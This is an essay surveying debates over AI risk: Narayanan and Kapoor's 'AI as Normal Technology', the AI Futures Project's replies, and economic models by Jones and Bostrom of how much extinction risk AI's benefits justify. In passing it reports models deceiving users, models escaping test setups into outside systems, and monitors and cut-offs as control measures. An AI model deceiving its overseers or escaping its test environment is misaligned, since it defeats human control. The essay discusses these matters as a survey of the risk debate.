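The record of past technologies cannot include human extinction. If 1,000 planets each developed a technology with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone there, people would survive on about 900 of them, and their historians would all report that fears of extinction had always proved wrong. They would report the same thing if the technology had been perfectly safe.

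Survival can still be evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers disagree about whether humanity can reason the same way, because the prisoner was alive before the shots, whereas people today would never have been born if an earlier catastrophe had killed everyone. In any case, few past technologies could have killed everyone, and having survived the others is no evidence about one that could.

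Near misses are more informative, because people survive to record them. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false. If ten incidents each had a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of escaping all ten was about 60 percent. The 5 percent is a guess, and each near miss shows that some safeguard worked. Still, investigators learn more from examining what prevented disaster each time than from counting the years without a war. AI companies' reports of models that reached the internet from badly configured tests are useful for the same reason.

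Experts who named a specific mechanism have a mixed record. The 1922 warning about lead dust was right. The chemists who warned about CFCs in 1974 were right that chlorine would destroy ozone, but nobody had predicted that the worst loss would come over Antarctica. Berg and his colleagues worried that gut bacteria might spread tumour genes, but experiments on mice gave little support to that fear. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats by a process that does not seem to occur in people. The swine flu campaign relied partly on theories that flu strains return in regular cycles, but the strain did not return on schedule.

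These cases are too few to show how often warnings prove right. But they show that experts have erred in both directions, and that a warning with a definite mechanism gives researchers something to test. Researchers can already test some warnings about AI on existing models, for instance by checking whether a model deceives its users or resists correction. As with the saccharin tests on rats, the results may not carry over, because a superintelligence might behave quite differently from the models available for testing.

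## AI as Normal Technology: the argument that AI will behave like earlier inventions

People who expect AI to change the world slowly usually compare it to electricity. The best-known case for the comparison is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Two weeks earlier, the research group AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes better than people at virtually every task within two years. Many readers have since treated the two as opposite sides of the debate.

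Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" in three ways. As a description, it means today's AI is a tool and not a humanlike mind. As a prediction, it means that people will stay in control of AI and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. As a prescription, it means governments should treat AI like other powerful technologies and avoid drastic intervention.

Electricity and the internet are normal in this sense, so a normal technology can be important. Its effects can also be hard to predict, as Narayanan and Kapoor explained in a September 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Many people had expected chatbots to affect mental health, but specific harms such as "AI psychosis" (delusions that a flattering chatbot encourages) surprised most observers. The widely predicted manipulation of elections with AI, meanwhile, had not happened.

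The essay's economic and safety arguments overlap little, so a reader can accept one without the other. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) found that the American economy looked much as one would expect from the essay, with average growth and unemployment under 5 percent. But he thought AI's dangers were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation.

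### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from progress in applications, and both of these from diffusion. The AI examples in this table come from Narayanan's slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*:

| Stage | What happens | Electricity | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find a new method | The dynamo | Large language models |
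| Innovation | Companies turn it into products | Motors for factories | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | People learn to use the products | Owners replace a steam engine with a motor | People make simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | Organisations, habits and laws change | Owners rebuild the factory around a production line | Software tailored to each person |

Each stage takes time, even if the one before it was fast. Electricity did little for measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Replacing steam with electricity brought factory owners only small gains until they also changed the layout of the building, the organisation of the work and the way they hired and trained people.

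AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models are harder to check, as hospitals found with a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was using doctors' diagnoses to predict sepsis they had already recognized.

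Applications also take longer to develop when mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay comes from how much data current AI needs, and that future AI may need less.

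AI may learn to drive quickly, but proving that it drives safely takes longer, and faster learning would not shorten the test. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A new kind of car would therefore have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before the statistics alone could show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers.

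Exam results are a poor guide to an AI model's usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge that language models are good at retrieving. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement and has no answer key. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a profession's most important tasks tend to be the hardest to measure, and that AI researchers therefore overestimate the effect of better scores.

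### How fast AI is spreading

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his co-authors reply that Narayanan and Kapoor studied only the most cautious users. A hospital holds many meetings before it buys a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The paper cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It concludes that AI seems to have spread faster than any earlier technology.

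The group also doubts that companies wait for evidence that AI is reliable before deploying it. In July 2025 the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then began calling itself "MechaHitler". X briefly withdrew Grok, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new ability to hundreds of millions of people at once, but its effect depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. According to the study behind these figures, this raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies a gain of about a quarter in the hours when people used AI. According to the guide, almost a year after OpenAI released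 models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

The two sides also disagree about how much doctors use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent used a chatbot to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The gap between 12 percent and the other survey's 76 percent is too wide to reflect doctors' behaviour alone, so the surveys must have differed in whom they asked or what they counted as a clinical decision.

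By December 2026, a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among information and publishing firms, the share was above 60 percent. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs Against 319,000 Data Centre Construction* (2026) reports that the overall share had risen by only 0.4 percentage points. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so the figure is not directly comparable with those from earlier years.

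AI reached a quarter of businesses within four years of ChatGPT's release. The economic historian Paul David, on whose work Narayanan and Kapoor rely, found that electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Edison's station opened. David measured how much of the work electricity did, whereas the survey counts a business as an AI user even if a few employees only draft emails with a chatbot, so the two figures don't establish that AI has spread much faster.

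Jobs have changed little so far. American employers attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to a count by the bank Goldman Sachs. Its economists expect AI to displace about 9 percent of American workers over ten years, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026), which would be some 15 million people, or 125,000 a month. The announced layoffs leave out jobs that employers never filled, but even if the true total is much larger, most of the expected displacement has yet to happen. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) cites a survey by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in which employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut it.

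All of this is evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026, but it barely tests the AI Futures Project's forecast. Alexander's group bases that forecast mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces adopting AI quickly, so a dentist's office could ignore AI in 2026 whether the group or "AI as Normal Technology" is right. The group also expected AI to begin rapidly improving itself between mid-2027 and mid-2035.

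### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence a confused idea, because nobody can rank people, animals and machines on a single scale of intelligence. They prefer to discuss power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, and they see no useful sense in which it could be more intelligent than people who work with it.

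Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing without limit. But to cause a catastrophe, a capable system would also need to gain power and use it against people's interests. They would therefore limit the power AI systems have. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power from a very capable system, so they try to give it the right aims through alignment.

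Suppose a company lets an AI system handle its invoices. It could let the system prepare payments but require a person's approval to send more than $1,000. A monitor could flag unusual requests, and an automatic cut-off could stop the system after too many of them. Engineers have long used such methods in computer security and industrial safety. The company wouldn't need someone to approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that a poor safeguard because people soon start approving everything. They expect people to spend a growing share of their work specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it.

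Alexander's group mocks the argument about scales by pointing out that size also has many dimensions. It is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Likewise, Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew, even if nobody can rank him against Einstein.

A more damaging objection comes from the blogger oliviahelens, who argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that anyone who treats people and their AI as one unit will credit the people with every improvement in the AI. After losing to a computer in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one person and one computer. For years these teams beat the best computers playing alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor had called chess a special case because it rewards fast calculation. Oliviahelens replies that predicting protein shapes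 is not a matter of speed, yet the AI system AlphaFold does it far better than people ever did.

The disagreement can be tested by checking whether a person with an AI still does better than the AI alone. Where the AI does better alone, a company that keeps people in charge gets worse results, and the market forces that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would then favour less human control.

### Forecasting and persuasion

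In one of the essay's two predictions about the limits of AI, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Much of forecasters' error is due to chance, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought the best people were already close to the limit of accuracy. Alexander's group saw no reason for that limit to lie at the present human level, since forecasters had kept improving for decades.

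When oliviahelens replied to the essay in 2026, language models were already better at forecasting than the median member of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They still trailed the best human forecasters by about 20 percent, or roughly a year of progress at recent rates. The institute extrapolated that they would catch up in mid-2027.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not be meaningfully better than people at this skill, so parity alone would not refute them. A shrinking gap could end with the models either leveling off beside the best people or pulling ahead. If the models level off while still improving at other tasks, those people probably were near the limit. If the models pull clearly ahead, the prediction has failed, and Narayanan and Kapoor lose an important example of a skill they expected to stay within human reach.

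Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction was that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Oliviahelens cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments to the other person, was more persuasive than human debaters most of the time. That result does not settle the matter, because people risk nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this criticism of an earlier test, in which participants could lose at most a £20 bonus, which they could give to charity.

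### Accidents, arms races and misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor would make the companies that build and use AI responsible for accidents, with regulation where the market gives them too little reason to be careful. They use "arms race" to mean competitors deploying AI with inadequate oversight because careful companies lose business to reckless ones. The steamboat, coal mining and meatpacking industries went through similar races, which ended when regulators made companies bear the cost of the harm they did.

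More careful self-driving car companies have so far done better. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the market leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But neither markets nor regulators did much to restrain social media companies as they competed using recommendation algorithms. It is harder to trace a teenager's depression to a news feed than a crash to a car. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others social media.

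"AI as Normal Technology" expresses less concern about races between countries, because it argues that a country that deploys unsafe AI mostly harms itself. It points out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. The comparison is imperfect, since fallout from Chernobyl crossed many borders.

The essay also leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought needed a separate analysis. The AI Futures Project thinks this leaves out the main problem. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. A government that relies on civilian companies for military AI has a reason not to slow them down.

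Misuse is deliberate harm by a user. A model often cannot distinguish a request for a persuasive marketing email from one for a phishing email, because only the user knows how the email will be used. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that training models to refuse harmful requests will ever stop determined attackers. They put more trust in defences outside the model, such as spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. They would rather guard against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting dangerous materials than by limiting AI models.

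Oliviahelens calls engineered pathogens the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI, because a person could use a model to make one even if the model never acts on its own. Screening helps here too, but missing one deadly order in a thousand may not be good enough for a laboratory, even though that error rate would be excellent for a spam filter.

### Misalignment as a speculative risk

The essay treats catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative danger. Its example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and seizes the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody would give such a system much responsibility. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would fail its early trials, and its makers would redesign it.

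A deceptive system might behave well in trials and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but consider it an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and keep defences outside the model.

Alexander's group agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is near human ability, but compares using them against a much more capable AI to using a good password against a national intelligence service. Spy agencies have good computer security but still check whether their own employees work for the enemy, and the group thinks AI developers need alignment for the same reason. Adding more AI guards may not help if the guards are also misaligned.

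Narayanan and Kapoor define a speculative risk as one that may turn out to be zero once people know more. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations ruled out the impact. Nuclear war, in their view, is not speculative, because no observation could show that its risk is zero. The AI Futures Project calls this distinction incoherent because forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war as well, and an all-knowing observer would give either kind of event a probability of 0 or 100 percent.

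The definition is useful because it leaves room for research into a speculative risk. Astronomers urgently observed the asteroid when it had a 2 percent chance of impact, and Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want more research on AI's dangers. But the definition is less useful when a danger could grow or arrive before the uncertainty is resolved. Astronomers had seven years before the possible impact, and the asteroid did not change while they watched it. Alexander's group recalls that some people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as too speculative in early 2020, and that the virus was everywhere by the time the uncertainty had gone.

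The essay also assumes that danger comes mostly from deploying AI rather than developing it. In 2026, AI models entered outside companies' systems while their developers were testing them. These incidents are evidence against the assumption, because the harm did not depend on anyone adopting a product.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means keeping powerful AI in few hands, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor reject it in favour of resilience. They argue that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and costs keep falling, so governments would need ever more intrusive controls to enforce it. If everyone relied on a few models, one flaw would also expose them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

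They sort resilience measures into four groups:

- protecting social foundations such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building knowledge and capacity, for example through transparency rules and technical experts in government
- setting up direct safeguards such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI widely, through competition and open models

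According to "AI as Normal Technology", the first three groups of policies should help whatever AI turns out to be. The paper also cautiously recommends spreading AI widely, which would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control. It therefore says governments should be ready to change course. People who expect AI to be normal and people who worry about superintelligence disagree on this policy, and a compromise would satisfy neither side.

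The AI Futures Project supports many of the same measures and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75 percent allies, but it doubts that decentralizing a technology makes it easier to respond to surprises. A government trying to cut off a terrorist group's money, for example, would find it easier to deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Thompson with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say three features each make an intervention more extraordinary: restricting people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdening people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypassing ordinary lawmaking. A presidential order banning the release of a model because criminals might misuse it would have all three. They don't rule such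 measures out, but they want stronger justification for them.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that nonproliferation will work less well for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium. AI requires advanced chips, and the paper describes American limits on chip exports as a modest measure. But it estimates that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so the limits do little to keep dangerous abilities from criminals. It also notes that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and that encryption later made online banking possible.

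In the 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor clarify that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, because attackers don't have to retrain staff before they benefit from AI, as a hospital does. Safety from attackers depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on how well society has prepared. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at this kind of preparation, because it requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company.

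Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview supports both halves of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since rivals soon caught up and many defenders could not make repairs fast enough. But some partners used the head start, so temporarily limiting access can improve resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such limits for testing before release, which they consider only mildly extraordinary.

Resilience works only if society survives the shock and recovers. Society can recover from most cyberattacks and many disasters but not from human extinction, so the choice of resilience over restriction depends on how seriously one takes the danger of extinction, which "AI as Normal Technology" calls speculative.

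### AI that speeds up AI research

Alexander's group disagrees with the essay mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds even better AI. The group argues that slow adoption in hospitals and factories would not delay this process, because AI companies face little regulation and use their own models immediately. The resulting systems could help remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

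Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of AI research to increase gradually. They argue that even if it became very fast, an AI could not overcome external obstacles, such as drug trials, laws and the habits of organisations, by redesigning itself. Alexander's group answers that gradual growth can still be extremely steep. In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

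Automation is advancing quickly inside at least one company, OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so the models may have improved less than these figures suggest.

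People still supply most of the ideas behind new AI models. According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea they identified. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of these researchers had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long. Others said the agents still lacked research taste and their work needed close review before anyone scaled it up.

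*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, bases the claim in its title on two case studies, which it calls early evidence. It argues that most tests of AI research miss this weakness because they set narrow tasks on which success is easy to check, and agents now make progress on such tasks. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and three co-authors criticised Google for leaving out details of its experiment but acknowledged mounting evidence that agents can work alone on some tasks for very long periods.

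A simple calculation shows why both sides can claim this evidence. Suppose AI does a share *f* of research work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast:

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 46 percent | 1.9 times as fast |
| 90 percent | 10 times as fast |
| 99 percent | 100 times as fast |

OpenAI's 46 percent applies only to tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to delegate, so the true share is probably lower. Limited computing power would also hold back the larger speed-ups. Even so, the gains would become very large if AI took over the hardest part of the work, though they stay modest while people still have to do it. A rising success rate on routine tasks therefore fits both views. A model that repeatedly invented training methods as good as the best human ones would support the AI Futures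 Project's view of how fast AI can improve, but it would refute Narayanan and Kapoor only if its effects also reached hospitals, factories and government offices within a few years.

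## How much risk AI's benefits could justify: manifestos and models

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest benefits to take decades. Others expect them within a few years, and some conclude that slowing AI would kill people whom AI could have saved. Several researchers have tried to calculate how much danger such benefits would justify. Their answers range from no risk to any risk short of certain human extinction, depending on their assumptions.

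### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded the browser company Netscape, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October 2023. The encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* counts about 108 statements in the manifesto's 5,200 words. Most are exhortations with little argument. Andreessen names "enemies", including the precautionary principle, and "patron saints", including Deutsch. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023) reported that he also hopes for a population of 50 billion that settles other planets.

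Andreessen's case against slowing AI takes up only a few lines. He writes that AI could prevent deaths from many common causes, including car crashes and pandemics, so slowing it would mean more deaths. He calls deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

Andreessen is right that delaying a useful technology can kill people, as the estimates for Golden Rice suggest. But he counts only the deaths that AI would prevent, not those it might cause. By the same reasoning, someone could call it murder to release an AI that goes on to kill people.

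About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76 percent of the 8.2 billion alive. Suppose AI could prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 62 million deaths, but it would still save more lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by over 0.76 percentage points. If AI could prevent only a third of deaths, a reduction of about 0.25 points would be enough. Whether a delay would cause more deaths than it prevents therefore depends on how much AI can do for medicine and how much safer a year's work would make it.

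### Amodei's case for fast medical progress

Dario Amodei, who was a biologist before he worked on AI, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can direct experiments. Its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

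Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. They include genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks a shortage of talent limits how often they come, because the same researchers often make several of them, sometimes on small budgets. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Because many of these discoveries do not depend on one another, AI systems working as researchers could pursue many at once. Amodei guesses that they would make such discoveries at least ten times as often as people do.

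He also lists five things that would hold even a very intelligent AI back:

- experiments take time, because cells and animals live at their own pace
- researchers sometimes lack the data to choose between theories
- some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict
- laws, habits and institutions are slow to change
- nobody can break the laws of physics

Because of these limits, he doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year. He is less worried about clinical trials. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The mRNA vaccines against Covid worked very well and won approval in nine months.

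Amodei's reasoning is stronger on discoveries than on lifespan. He suggests that people could live to 150, since life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century. But much of that rise came from preventing deaths in childhood, as he acknowledges, and that gain cannot be repeated. Demographers estimate that curing all cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy, because most of the people saved would later die of something else. To live to 150, people would need drugs that slow ageing. A trial of such a drug could take decades, unless researchers find early signs that reliably show whether it works.

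Amodei described a world in which everything goes right, so his essay estimates what people could gain from AI but leaves open how much risk they should take to get it. He wrote that the risks were the only obstacle to this future.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, told the university's institute for economic policy research (SIEPR) that AI could be more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), published in an economics journal in 2024, asks how long a society should use an AI that brings both fast growth and a risk of extinction.

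In Jones's main example, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10 percent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of use also brings a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. To compare the two, Jones needs a value for a year of life. American estimates put the value of a 40-year-old's life at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

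Using the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10 percent in every later year. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing all of those years, each worth six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss is equivalent to 6 percent of consumption in those years. The gain is larger, so people should continue. But as they grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so a year of life is worth more dollars. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10 percent gain.

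How soon they reach that point depends on the utility function, a formula for how good a year of life is at each level of consumption. With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c* years of consumption, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. This equals 10 when ln *c* is 4, which means people consume about 55 times as much as today. At 10 percent growth, compounded continuously, that takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1 percent yearly risk is *e*^(−0.4), or 67 percent. In this version of the model, people should accept a one-third chance of extinction.

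Economists often assume that the value of extra money falls faster than logarithmic utility implies. They measure the rate with a risk-aversion parameter, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter rather than half. A year of life is then worth 7*c* − 1 years of consumption, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of its starting level. This equals 10 when *c* is 11/7, or 1.57. People should therefore stop after about 4.5 years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

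| Risk-aversion parameter | Years of use | Consumption afterwards, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 percent |

The answers differ so much because, with a parameter of 2, money can improve life only up to a limit. The utility of a year is 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and would be 7 with infinite consumption. Unlimited wealth would improve each year by only a sixth, which is a poor reason to risk everyone's life. Logarithmic utility has no such limit, so if AI could make consumption infinite at once, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

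The model is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2 percent, the expected loss at the start is 12 percent, more than the 10 percent gain, so people should not use the AI at all. Using it is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below 1.67 percent. Jones calls his figures for the yearly risk "completely made up". He wanted to show which assumptions matter, and did not mean the 40 years as a recommendation.

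Rich and poor people would also choose differently. With a parameter of 2 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, someone who consumes twice the American average values a year of life at 13 years of consumption and would never start, while someone who consumes half the average values it at 2.5 years of consumption and would continue for about 11 years. Any single decision about AI would therefore impose too much risk on some people or withhold growth that others want.

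### What longer lives change

Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens lives. In a second model, the whole risk of extinction comes at once, when people adopt the AI, and faster growth then continues indefinitely. With a risk-aversion parameter of 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth. If AI also halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, they should accept up to 29 percent.

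Longer life has this effect because an extra year, unlike an extra dollar, is worth as much as the one before it. Jones discounts future years by 1 percent annually. Adding the death rate gives a total discount of 2 percent without AI and 1.5 percent with it, so the expected future is worth a third more with AI. That alone would justify a 25 percent risk, and higher consumption accounts for the rest of the acceptable risk.

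The result depends on a doubling of lifespan that nobody has shown to be possible. It also assumes that people must choose between this AI now and no such AI ever. If they could get the same medical advances later at a lower risk, many would prefer to wait. Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out the options of waiting and spending on safety. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to allow pauses. After a correction to the code in 2025, the results showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

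Jones has since written a paper about spending on safety too, which he lists in the slides for a 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. His earlier figures suggest that safety is worth a great deal. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, or two and a half years of consumption.

### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom spent much of his career warning about existential risk, so his latest paper surprised some readers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Bostrom argues that people who liken it to Russian roulette forget that everyone alive is already going to die, and that about 170,000 people die every day.

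His simplest calculation counts only the remaining years of people now alive, who have about 40 left on average. He assumes that a superintelligence that turned out well would stop ageing, so that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so the break-even risk is 97.1 percent.

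The figure is so high because 1,400 years is so long. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33.3 percent. With the 150-year lifespan Amodei describes, the average person would have about 120 years left, and the break-even risk would be 67 percent.

The break-even risk also falls if people care less about the distant future. When Bostrom makes each year count 3 percent less than the one before, most of the 1,400 years hardly matter, and the break-even risk is about 44 percent. He also notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, so he tries a utility function in which extra years gradually lose value. But the function is so slightly curved that, without discounting, it implies people would accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, which few would do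 either.

### When to launch

A patient can sometimes wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore also asks how long people should wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. In his basic model, without discounting, the best delay depends on the initial risk and on how much of it researchers remove each year:

| Initial risk of extinction | Risk falls 1 percent a year | Risk falls 10 percent a year | Risk falls 50 percent a year |
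|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20 percent | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80 percent | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. If the research is very slow, waiting is usually pointless, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

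However, this basic model exaggerates the loss of life from a short delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which is roughly the death rate of Americans in their early seventies. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year, compared with 62 million based on his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day.

The difference matters most in the middle of the table. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 18 percent, which gains each person 28 years on average (2 percent × 1,400). With a death rate of 2.5 percent, each person also loses about 28 years on average by waiting (2.5 percent × 80 percent × 1,400), so there is little reason to wait long. With the real death rate of 0.76 percent, the loss is only 8.5 years, and Bostrom's formula gives a best delay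 of about 11 years instead of eight months. The actual best delay would be slightly shorter, because today's population would age in the meantime.

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until a superintelligence is ready to launch, then perhaps pause before using it widely. Researchers could learn much more during the pause, because they could examine the actual system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, then by 25 percent over the next year, and then by 5 percent a year. An initial risk of 20 percent would fall to about 10.5 percent in the first 16 months, but only to about 8 percent over the following five years. The best time to launch in this model is therefore after 16 months.

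These rates are guesses, and the advice depends on them. If researchers found that their methods did not work on the finished system, the risk would hardly fall during the pause. The developers would also have to keep a dangerous system secure while rivals caught up. Bostrom suggests using safety tests to decide when to launch, but in his model a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes each test 80 percent of the time.

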